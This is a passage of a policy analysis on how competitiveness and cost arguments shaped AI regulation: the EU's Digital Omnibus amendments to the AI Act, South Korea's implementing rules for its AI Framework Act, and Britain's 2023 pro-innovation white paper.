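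Mario Draghi's report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, came out the same month and gave these complaints more authority than company letters had. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also criticised overlaps between the AI Act and data protection law. But much of his programme depended on governments integrating their markets or finding the extra 750 to 800 billion euros of investment he estimated Europe needed each year. The Commission can propose to amend a law without either, which may be why his advice on regulation advanced quickly.

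The AI Liability Directive was dropped early in the simplification effort. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the harm. In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same day, but his speech can't have caused the withdrawal, because the work programme would have taken more than a day to write.

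The directive had never become law, so its withdrawal took no existing right from anyone. But it weakened a common argument for relaxing the AI Act, that people can rely on liability law instead. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software sold from December 2026, but only for people who suffer injury, property damage or lost data. It doesn't help an applicant whom a program rejects because of her age. She could still sue under discrimination law, but one of the main difficulties is getting evidence about the program, which the withdrawn directive was meant to make easier.

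In mid-2025, calls to simplify the AI Act grew into calls to pause it. In June the industry association DIGITALEUROPE published detailed proposals for simplifying the Act. That month Poland, which then chaired the Council, made simpler digital rules a priority to "reduce burdens on businesses", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In July more than 40 chief executives asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, borrowing a phrase from the EU's recent postponement of rules on sustainability reporting. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause. In September Draghi asked for a pause on the high-risk duties only, until their drawbacks were better understood. Start-ups made a somewhat different complaint in European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), objecting to a "patchwork of digital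 laws" with duplicate documents and uneven enforcement.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the savings estimates discussed earlier and proposed the delay that its spokesman had ruled out in July. It had a better reason than the letters, because Europe's standards organisations had not finished the technical standards for the AI Act and many member states had not set up the authorities that were to supervise it. Companies normally follow such standards to show that a product meets the high-risk duties, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, a ten-person company would have had to work out for itself, probably with a lawyer, how much testing was enough. Some of the cost of complying in August 2026 would therefore have come from the EU's own lateness, and a delay could remove that part without permanently giving up any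 duty.

This reasoning supports delaying the duties until the standards are ready, which is roughly what the Commission proposed. Its plan tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators turned those into fixed start dates. In written comments in February 2026, Ireland had called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark had agreed. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they also prevent the duties from beginning early if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, companies will face a deadline without them, as they did in 2026.

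### Double obligations and fragmentation

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk either because of its use, such as hiring, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate. An annex lists these product laws in two sections. Section A listed twelve laws, and manufacturers of the products they cover must follow both the AI Act and the relevant product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for the sector. Parliament wanted to move all twelve Section A laws to Section B.

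German politicians and companies argued for this most strongly. According to Politico reporting relayed by the Croatian news site tportal, Germany told the other governments in April that manufacturers faced double obligations, overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty. Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) pointed out that the Commission itself had proposed to move medical devices to Section B. On 19 April Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, with a promise to help free industrial AI from EU rules. He compared the rules to a straitjacket (a corset in heise online's translation), a comparison that leaves out the people who work beside the machines.

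Two days later, The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026) carried an interview with Roland Busch, the head of Siemens. He said most of the company's one-billion-euro investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Investing there doesn't exempt Siemens from the AI Act for anything it sells in Europe, but the burden could still affect where it develops and launches a product first. Busch also called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data. Exempting machines from the AI Act would not address that objection, which concerns the EU's data rules.

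The complaint about double obligations is serious, and how far it justifies an exemption depends on how much the laws overlap. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes. Suppose the truck's manufacturer spends 300 hours on the safety file for machinery law and 200 on the file for the AI Act, and 120 of those 200 hours repeat work from the first file. Removing the repetition would save the company 120 hours. Removing the AI Act altogether would save another 80, but those are the hours in which someone checks, for example, whether the training data included people who were partly hidden.

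Denmark, Slovenia and Spain's *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal paper for the negotiations, made this argument in detail by comparing the AI Act with the EU's Machinery Regulation. The AI Act requires manufacturers to manage the quality of their training data, while the Machinery Regulation has no rule on this. The AI Act also requires them to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, while the Machinery Regulation requires a register of complaints and immediate corrective action. The three governments also opposed a proposed clause under which a company would satisfy the AI Act if it followed a product law with "the same objectives". They wrote that two laws can both aim at product safety but "differ radically" in what they require.

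Their comparison was accurate for the Machinery Regulation as it stood, but Parliament also wanted the Commission to add AI requirements to the product laws, which would have made the gap temporary. Caroli, who had worked on the original AI Act in Parliament, notes that the Commission was to do this "at some unspecified future date". The exemption would have started at once, so it would have been deregulation until the Commission added those requirements.

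Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, also warned that the transfer would split a single framework into parallel sets of rules. A firm that sells the same camera software to makers of forklifts, toys and surgical robots could then have to meet three versions of the requirements instead of one. The three governments added that standards committees were already writing common standards for all sectors and would have to start again for each. This would have delayed the standards further, and late standards were the main reason for the Omnibus.

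The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, also expected more bureaucracy. Its members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in strict rules, but they would also be paid for testing under sectoral rules.

Technology companies in the United States ask for one law instead of many, while European manufacturers asked to leave a common law for twelve separate ones. The difference probably comes from what they sell. A company that makes only machines wants as few laws as possible on machines, whereas a supplier to many industries wants the same law for all of them. Arguments about the cost to "industry" therefore depend on which companies the speaker means.

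### The compromise on machinery

On 23 April the member states refused to weaken the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Talks with Parliament then failed at the end of the month. Without a deal, the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring would have begun on 2 August, before the standards were finished, so even governments that disliked the exemption had a reason to compromise. Caroli reports that Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, against the wishes of the Social Democrats in his coalition, and that France and Italy came to support Germany's position. Negotiators reached the agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May.

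Only machinery moved to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties begin for the other eleven product groups. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. This covers most of what Denmark, Slovenia and Spain feared losing.

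That list leaves out some duties, including the AI Act's requirement that employers tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Commission does not have to carry this duty over for machinery, and the Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers. Other labour law may fill the gap, but that will vary by country.

Social Europe calls the period until the new rules apply a "two-year limbo". This is a little unfair, because AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, won't have to meet the high-risk duties until August 2028 either. Machines must still meet the general safety requirements of their own law, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* emphasises. The main danger is that the Commission misses its deadline, which would leave forklift makers with no AI-specific duties while lift makers had them. Given how late the standards were, this is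 a reasonable worry.

For the other eleven groups, legislators adopted something close to the test described above. By August 2027 the Commission must identify AI Act duties that it can limit because a product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection". It may limit them only if the overall level of protection does not fall. This test is much stricter than asking whether two laws have the same objectives. Officials will still have to judge what counts as equivalent, and manufacturers will no doubt press them to interpret the term broadly.

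The narrower definition of a safety component could matter more than the transfer of machinery, since it applies to every product. An AI function that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's emergency brake still qualifies. A program that speeds up a production line is harder to classify, because the manufacturer can describe its purpose as efficiency even if workers get hurt more often at the higher speed. An inspector would have to show that the program would endanger workers if it malfunctioned, and harm it causes while working as intended may not count.

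The new law doesn't remove all the overlaps, and its preamble is inconsistent about how many there are. One recital says that the AI Act adds to product law "without duplicating" it, while another says that applying the Act together with the Machinery Regulation might lead to overlaps. Both could be true if the duties differ but companies have to document them separately. In that case, joint forms and standards, which the law also requires, would address the problem more directly than an exemption.

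### Differences between governments

Ten governments opposed Germany's proposal, according to tportal. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain warned of deregulation, and Greece, Portugal, Romania and Latvia supported them. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* also names Hungary among the opponents. Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, said his country was "in favour of simplification, but not deregulation". Germany had by then reduced its demand. At the end of April, Markus Richter, a German state secretary, had proposed moving only the industrial laws and leaving the rest in Section A.

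The governments split differently from issue to issue. France supported Germany on machinery and was the only country that explicitly wanted to abolish the registration duty, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. But France joined Spain, Belgium and Malta in insisting that companies should keep the main responsibility for training their staff in AI. Austria opposed Germany on machinery but wanted to shift part of the training duty from companies to governments and the Commission. Estonia argued that such training was itself necessary for competitiveness, and asked which "challenges" in applying the Act the amendments were supposed to solve.

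Spain pressed for the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, and Ireland supported it. Finland didn't want new prohibitions in the Omnibus because they might delay the law until August, and it thought companies needed to know their duties in advance. Concern for business could therefore lead one government to ask for an exemption and another to ask for fewer changes.

Caroli connects Germany's position with its "struggling companies". *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), from the organisers of the Hannover Messe trade fair, calls the compromise a signal to an industry that had complained of overregulation for months. The opponents also appealed to competitiveness. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain called a common law for all sectors "a competitive asset" for European businesses.

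### The case against the Omnibus

*AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by the digital rights network EDRi, asked Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement. It argued that people affected by AI systems in workplaces, schools and courts would wait longer for protection, and that the shorter register would make it harder to find out whether companies had classified their systems honestly. It said the Commission should have focused on standards, guidance and enforcement instead of reopening the Act. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was using a fast procedure for changes that were more than technical.

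EDRi's concerns about machinery went beyond physical safety, because AI in a machine can also set the pace of work or monitor its operators. However, the AI Act separately lists software that allocates tasks or monitors workers as high-risk, and that category remains. An AI system that does either inside a machine should therefore still fall under the Act, though a manufacturer could claim that the system only optimises production.

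EDRi's argument about precedent is stronger. Legislators amended the high-risk rules before anyone had applied them, so they had only predictions of what the rules would cost. If companies learn that a law stays negotiable until it takes effect, they have less reason to prepare for it and more reason to lobby. But legislators could hardly have ignored missing standards just because the Act was new. A short bill that changed only the dates would have dealt with that problem and done less to reward companies that hoped for weaker rules.

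Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, defended the Omnibus on 5 May. She called simpler rules "very important" for innovation and investment in Europe, and said that legislators had to consider both the opportunities and the risks of AI. The law's preamble promises simpler compliance "without reducing the level of protection" that the AI Act seeks. That promise is convincing for the joint assessments and shared documents, but not for the delay, because applicants before December 2027 will lack the protection of duties that only start then. The Commission would do better to argue that the duties would have protected people badly without standards.

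Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*). By July, industry was complaining that deregulation was too slow, and digital rights groups were complaining that it had gone too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Each side would have had reason to complain whatever the result, so their complaints don't prove that the law is balanced. Busch had already called the Commission's original proposal too limited to help Siemens much.

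Medical devices may be the next sector in dispute. The final law left them in Section A, but the Commission has separately proposed moving them out. The TÜV-Verband has warned against the move, and Mondaq reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors wants the AI Act to keep covering medical devices.

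## Promotion before regulation in South Korea

European legislators relaxed the AI Act by amending it. In South Korea, the National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and the Ministry of Science and ICT then used implementing rules to reduce the law's cost to companies. The rules consist of a binding decree and a set of guidelines that explain how the ministry interprets the law.

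*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of both stages. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU's approach, and later worked with a presidential council that told the ministry to amend the law. Because he took part in these events, his account of people's motives calls for more caution than his description of the legal texts, which readers can check.

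### Allow first, regulate later

The principle of "allow first, regulate later" lets companies sell a new technology without meeting special conditions, and the government restricts it only once problems appear. The Korean government made this its basic approach to AI in a national strategy of December 2019. The science ministry then tried to keep a clause stating the principle in the AI bill. The clause imposed no specific duty, but officials and judges could have relied on it when interpreting the rest of the law.

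Byoung-il Oh, who heads the digital rights group Jinbonet, summarises the case for promotion before regulation in an article for APC, an international network of civil society groups. Industry and government argued that companies and public bodies had only begun to adopt AI, so Korea should first make its AI companies competitive abroad and could introduce rules on risks gradually. This argument has some merit, because a government that waits can see which harms actually occur, and small companies don't have to pay to prevent harms that would never have occurred. Oh answers that public institutions and businesses already use AI widely in recruitment, and that the police have reportedly tested cameras designed to predict crime.

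The principle works best for products whose failures people notice quickly and can easily fix. If a translation program makes mistakes, customers complain and the maker corrects it. Hiring programs draw few complaints, so a government that waited for complaints might conclude that there was nothing to regulate.

In February 2023 a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a bill that combined several proposals. Civil society groups attacked it at a press conference in March, and in August the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that legislators delete the "allow first" clause and require human rights impact assessments. Park writes that this opposition held up the bill, which lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Members of the next Assembly introduced nineteen bills on the subject and dropped the clause while reviewing them.

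The National Assembly passed a combined bill on 26 December 2024, during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. Oh complains that the bill went through only two subcommittee meetings and that both main parties sided with technology companies. The chairman of the legislation committee admitted that parts of the bill might be unfinished, but wanted to pass it and amend it later.

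The ministry still prioritized promotion after losing its clause. Most of the Act's provisions promote AI. According to Park, officials hinted that they had mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and had accepted regulation to win over civil society groups and progressive lawmakers. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry announced that it "focuses on industry promotion" and follows the principle of "minimum necessary regulation".

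### How the implementing rules reduced the burden

In April 2025 a member of the Assembly proposed postponing enforcement for three years. The Human Rights Commission urged caution, and the bill failed to win enough support in committee. The ministry offered companies a grace period instead. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, examined the draft decree that September and wrote in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry had promised an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" in its own documents.

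Under the final policy, the ministry imposes no fines for at least a year and investigates only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Companies must still legally meet their duties during this time, which matters to firms whose customers insist on lawful products. But a company that quietly ignores the ordinary duties risks little.

The fines will be small even after the grace period. A company that would have to spend 100 million won to comply, for example, would save 70 million by breaking the law and paying the maximum fine of 30 million. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service, which could cost much more. A three-month suspension of a product that earns 50 million won a month would cost the company 150 million. How well the law deters violations will therefore depend more on the ministry's willingness to issue such orders than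 on the fine.

The frontier duties apply only to systems that developers trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same number as in California and ten times the European threshold. A system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could broadly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. Park reports that no Korean model had reached the threshold when he wrote, while a few American ones, such as Grok 4, probably had. The duties therefore cost Korean developers nothing at first and could burden national industry only through future Korean models. Park objects on technical grounds that the threshold counts only training computation, while newer systems gain much of their ability from computation they perform when someone uses them.

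The ministry had the most room to interpret the rules on high-impact AI, the Korean term for high-risk AI. The Act lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it is also likely to have a significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights. The ministry could have added areas by decree, but Min notes that it chose not to. The guidelines then narrowed the listed areas. AI in hiring counts if it makes decisions fully automatically, and AI in medical services counts if professionals cannot actively intervene.

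The ministry said that few existing uses qualified apart from highly autonomous vehicles. But the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the operators' duties if they comply with the law on such vehicles. Similar exemptions cover digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships. The ministry was trying to prevent the double regulation that German manufacturers complained of, and the exemptions are reasonable where the sectoral laws cover the same risks.

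Limiting the category to full automation is harder to defend. A recruiter can sometimes catch a program's mistake, but one who reads only the program's top 50 of 2,000 applications never sees the rest. The European test of actual influence fits such cases better.

Legislators pushed for stricter rules as well as lighter ones. The chairperson of the Assembly's science committee told the ministry to require at least one visible or audible notice on AI-generated content that is otherwise marked only in machine-readable form. Park considers this pointless for people who already know they are using AI. But others who later see a downloaded picture may not know that AI made it.

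### How "users" came to include businesses

The Act defines affected persons as well as users, but it mostly protects users. The EU's AI Act mainly protects the people a system affects, such as job applicants. Korean companies must have a plan to protect their users and must tell them in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service, so a job applicant doesn't count as one. The main exception is the impact assessment, in which a company considers a system's effects on people's fundamental rights, but companies only have to "endeavor" to carry one out and face no penalty if they don't.

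The wording came from the legislators, and Park considers it a mistake. He thinks the ministry's history may have added to the confusion. The part of the ministry that handles AI policy grew out of a telecommunications regulator, and telephone companies do owe duties to their users, including business users. An environmental law, he points out, protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, not just its buyer.

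The ministry's guidelines also narrowed the range of businesses expected to have duties under the Act. The Act places duties on two kinds of "AI business operator". One develops and provides AI. The other uses a developer's AI to provide products or services, and many readers took this to mean deployers, such as a company that screens applicants with a program it has bought. The ministry was worried about the burden on every industry in which companies use AI, so it stressed the word "provides". Lawyers had expected a company that screens applicants to have duties, but it does not provide AI to anyone, so the guidelines treat it as a user, one of those the law protects.

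Removing deployers from the law saves money because there are so many of them. If a developer sells a hiring program to 500 companies and each would have had to spend 3 million won on supervising it, the ministry's reading of the law saves them 1.5 billion won in total. The developer can also check for bias once on behalf of all 500. But a program that is fair at one company may be unfair at another, for example because a manager has set it to favour applicants without career gaps, and the developer may never learn of that setting.

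### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a developer makes a program that reads applications and rejects unsuitable ones without human involvement. A start-up resells the program unchanged to a retail company, which uses it to fill 20 jobs. The program rejects a qualified applicant. If the program counts as high-impact AI, the ministry's guidelines divide the duties as follows.

| Party | Status under the guidelines | Main duties | To whom |
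|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI business operator | Manage risks, test the program, explain how it reaches results, plan for human control, keep records | Mostly the retailer, as user |
| Start-up that resells it | AI business operator | Manage risks, carry out an explanation policy, monitor the program in use, try to assess its impact | Mostly the retailer, as user |
| Retailer | User | None | – |
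| Applicant | Affected person | None | – |

The retailer chose the program and decided to let it reject people, but it has no duties to the applicant under the Act. It doesn't have to tell her that a program rejected her or give her a reason. The guidelines recommend that operators consider affected persons when planning how to protect users, and ask for their views once or twice every six months. Park finds no basis in the Act for these recommendations. The developer and the start-up have no contact with the applicant and may not know that she exists.

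If a recruiter at the retailer confirms each rejection, the program probably isn't high-impact, and the duties in the table don't apply. But the lawyer Kang Ji-won told a seminar in Seoul in November 2026 that someone has to establish how far a program's score influenced the human decision, and that the criteria for this remain unclear (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

The law may have another gap if the retailer writes the program itself. Kang gave the example of a lender that assesses loans with its own AI. The lender provides customers with loans, not AI, so it could claim that it is neither kind of operator and has no duty to tell applicants it used AI. Kang did not say this reading was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out, because people who don't know that AI was involved can hardly challenge the result. Under the same reading, a retailer that wrote its own program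 would not be an operator, so nobody would have an operator's duties when it rejected an applicant.

Employers' representatives have the opposite complaint. 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports that the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act in October 2026, and that businesses objected to rules that treat in-house AI like services for outside customers. But another lawyer explained in 이 (2026), *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, that a company does not become an operator merely because its staff use AI internally. His example was a program that summarises documents, which is very different from one that refuses loans. Both complaints may come from the same vague wording, which companies can read as a duty or an exemption depending on how cautious they are.

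A court could reject the ministry's interpretation, because guidelines don't bind judges. Park thinks the words "by use of" in the Act fit deployers better than developers or resellers. If a judge agreed, the retailer would have to manage the program's risks and assign someone to supervise it. Even then, the applicant might have no right to notice, because she would still be an affected person rather than a user. Other laws may protect her better. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which a strong agency enforces.

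### What ministry, industry and critics wanted

The science ministry had aims besides keeping companies' costs low. It wanted to pass a law quickly, and Park believes it chose one law for all sectors partly to gain authority over AI before other ministries did. If it had cared only about costs, it could have left AI to existing sectoral regulators, as Park had recommended. The ministry also expected the public to blame the government if a serious accident happened and no law existed, which gave even a government that puts promotion first a reason to regulate.

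Start-ups complained of an excessive burden, and a December 2025 report by Startup Alliance described companies that knew little about the law and had hardly prepared for it. The ministry's efforts to cut costs made one of their problems worse, because many of the duties that the guidelines took away from deployers fell on companies that resell AI. In the hiring example, the start-up must try to assess how a program will affect applicants it will never meet, on behalf of a retailer that knows far more about them and probably has more money.

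Korea's large platforms, such as Naver and Kakao, liked the promotional parts of the Act but worried about the duties. Few countries still have large platforms of their own. Naver had 63 per cent of the Korean search market in 2025, and Google had 30 per cent. Park considers the platforms' survival critical to Korea's ability to depart from the EU's approach despite pressure from civil society to follow it.

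American companies also influenced the rules. In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, asked the Korean government not to require outside certification. It also asked that the high-impact duties apply to complete systems rather than to the models inside them, and that the rules clearly divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Korean officials considered such requests carefully because of Korea's alliance with the United States, its need for American technology and the risk of a trade dispute. But the group did not get everything it wanted, because the guidelines gave developers several duties that only a deployer can easily perform, such as monitoring a system in use.

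At a conference in October 2026, Frederico Costa, AWS's head of AI policy for the region, praised Korea's first year of guidance before enforcement as "the right order" (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). He contrasted Korea with Europe, where he said companies spend about 40 per cent of their technology budgets on complying with regulation. That figure doesn't measure the cost of AI safety rules, since the EU's high-risk duties had not begun. His better argument was that companies can meet a duty more easily once standards and guidance exist, as Europe's missing standards had shown.

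The Human Rights Commission published its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December 2025, a month before the Act took effect. Fifteen Korean civil society groups (2025), in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, summarised its eight requests:

1. Define the high-impact areas concretely, and include uses that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.
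2. Oblige operators of high-impact AI to protect affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and people who apply for loans.
3. Restrict the exemption for defence and national security, and let a national committee review each use of it.
4. Lower the threshold for safety duties from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.
5. Make operators keep documents for ten years instead of five, and turn their duty to "make efforts to cooperate" into a duty to cooperate.
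6. Have impact assessments check a system's intended purpose, repeat them before major changes, and let public bodies demand the documents.
7. Delete exceptions to government investigations that have no basis in the Act.
8. Include human rights experts in the national committee, in impact assessments and in the drafting of guidelines.

Several of these requests would cost companies money, which gave a ministry concerned about costs an obvious reason to resist them. The last request would cost companies almost nothing directly, but it could have changed which harms the rule writers considered.

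The coalition that published the summary included unions, consumer organisations, lawyers and digital rights groups. It endorsed all eight requests and accused the government of consistently favouring industry. Some of its members had also asked for European-style bans on certain uses of AI, but the Act contains none.

### Influence on the statute and on the rules

The coalition wrote that it had submitted opinions throughout the making of the Act, "yet very few of these views have been reflected". Park writes that civil society groups "exerted significant influence" during the legislative process, and names several that signed the coalition's statement. These claims seem to contradict each other, since both cover the period before the Act passed.

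Good evidence supports Park's claim. The groups opposed the "allow first" clause, and it was removed. Their objections also helped stop a bill that a subcommittee had already approved. If he is right about the officials' hints, then without pressure from the groups and their allies in the Assembly, the Act might have contained few duties or none.

The Act omits some of what the coalition asked for. It bans nothing and gives "affected persons" no rights to explanation or compensation, although, as Oh acknowledges, it does define the term. The groups delayed a bill and got a clause removed, but could not write the bill's provisions themselves. Park and the coalition can both be right about the statute, because Park measures the groups' influence by comparing the Act with what the ministry would have preferred, while the coalition compares it with its own demands.

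The coalition's claim is stronger for the implementing rules. The final decree kept the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the guidelines classed employers and hospitals as users whom the law protects. The ministry could make these choices without a vote in the Assembly, where the groups had allies. The public comment period on the draft ended on 22 December, the day after the Commission published its opinion, and the ministry held an explanatory session two days later. The coalition inferred that officials mainly wanted to hear from industry at the session, but admitted that it didn't know what they had discussed, so the session is weak evidence of exclusion. The final text is better evidence, though officials may have considered the groups' submissions and disagreed.

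Park believes that Korea should not have copied Europe, which gives him a reason to attribute the decision to activists and an ambitious ministry rather than to a real need for protection. He criticised the European approach for years and chaired a subcommittee of an association for AI law whose draft became a model for amending the Act. He also took part in the global cooperation work of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which adopted much of that model as Item 34 of its action plan. The science ministry finances part of his research, though he has sharply criticised its policy. He discloses most of these connections and stresses that the paper contains his personal views.

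Item 34 instructed the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" in the Act, which is close to the Commission's second request. But the item also called for lighter duties on operators and warned that conflicting laws could undermine "national AI competitiveness". Park, a critic of regulation, would require deployers to tell people that they use AI, but would at first ask only public bodies to assess its impact. A private employer would then have to tell a job applicant that it uses AI, but would not have to examine in advance whether its program might treat her unfairly.

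### The law's first year

By late 2026 the Assembly had amended the Act several times, mostly to promote AI. Amendments that took effect on 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases. The same amendments provide support for people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). In October the Cabinet approved another amendment, under which organisations that produce training data in government projects must generally share it from April 2027 (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

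Members of the Assembly had more varied plans. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that they introduced nine bills to amend the Act in six weeks of the summer. A conservative member wanted the state to designate and supervise models that could threaten national security. A member of the small Progressive Party wanted to classify AI that assigns tasks or manages staff as high-impact, and a Democratic Party member wanted to help companies by exempting simple photo editing from labelling. 안 mentions no bill that would replace "user" with "affected person".

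The bill counts show that safety was still a political concern. Between the start of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, members and the government proposed 477 bills that mention AI, according to 오마이뉴스's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The presidential council sorted 274 of them into four groups, with 157 under developing AI or spreading its use, 102 under preventing misuse, and 15 under safety and trust. Counting only the 15 would greatly understate the Assembly's concern about harm. The totals don't show which bills will pass.

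On 6 November the council adopted a framework for all this legislation. Under it, ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones and make rules predictable for companies. They should act at once when they have confirmed a danger to life, health or fundamental rights that the law clearly doesn't cover. This is more careful than "allow first, regulate later" because it commits the government to act when it finds harm. It still works poorly for hiring, where harm is hard to confirm. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said at the November seminar that the Act did too little to help victims obtain compensation. But he also wanted the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating.

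The ministry meanwhile began to revise its guidelines on high-impact AI. Companies could ask it whether a system was covered, but it had received only ten or so requests by September, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). Companies may have found the narrow criteria easy to apply, or many may not yet have looked at the law. When American AI executives called for a slower pace of development, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that Korea was in no position to slow down. He still justified safety rules by their benefit to national industry, arguing that safety measures would let the country develop AI faster.

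The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. The ministry hopes to publish the revised guidelines that month but has given itself until the end of June. If it started imposing fines in January and published them in June, companies would risk penalties for five months under criteria the ministry was already replacing.

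## Growth, sovereignty and development arguments in other countries

Governments in several other countries also present AI rules largely as a burden on the economy, but their fears differ. The growth argument is that rules must not slow productivity and leave the country with less income than it would have without them. This argument doesn't depend on a foreign rival. The catching-up argument is that the country is already behind and can't bear rules that the leaders could. The third argument is about development and sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. Those who make it fear that rules written elsewhere will entrench foreign firms. But other politicians cite sovereignty to defend domestic rules, which they present as a way to keep control.

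A single rule can support one of these arguments and not the others. Suppose all the makers of hiring software in a country are domestic and sell only at home, and a bias test costs them 10 million pounds a year. The growth argument applies because the people who run the tests could have produced something else, but the catching-up argument doesn't because no foreign company gains an advantage over them. Now suppose American companies also sell there, and the ministry accepts only test reports in a format they already use. Domestic companies would pay more to comply than their American rivals, so the sovereignty argument would apply even if the total cost were small.

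### Britain's white paper of 2023

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers promised in the announcement, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". They would not create an AI regulator. Existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields.

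Ministers presented Britain as ahead of the rest of Europe, with twice as many companies providing AI products and services as any other European country. They put the industry's contribution to the economy at 3.7 billion pounds. That was less than 0.2 per cent of British output, so most of the growth they hoped for had to come from other businesses using AI. The foreword, which FE News reprinted, also treated the EU as a rival in regulation, arguing that leaving it had freed Britain to become an "AI superpower" and that Britain's lighter approach would attract companies from overseas.

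According to the law firm Walker Morris (2023), the government chose not to legislate because it feared that regulating too early would place undue burdens on businesses. It did not rule out a later law to make regulators consider the principles consistently.

Ministers also complained that a "patchwork of legal regimes" confused businesses and cost them money. Companies in the United States make the same complaint to argue for one national law. The British government kept the separate regimes and asked each regulator to follow common principles. This was quick to introduce, but a bank still had to deal with several regulators. Even techUK, an industry association that supported the plan, asked for more coordination between the regulators.

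The government did talk about safety, but mostly as a way to win public trust so that people would adopt AI. In the University of Birmingham's *The government's preoccupation with innovation*, academics objected that seeking trust "for the sake of AI adoption" understated the role of citizens in democratic oversight. Their objection matters most for harms that people rarely discover, such as bias in hiring software. These harms don't reduce trust or adoption, so a government that valued trust only for the sake of adoption would have no reason to intervene.

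### Safety as the priority, still without a bill

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models. A witness later complained in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the government had reportedly delayed its consultation on the promised bill. The witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

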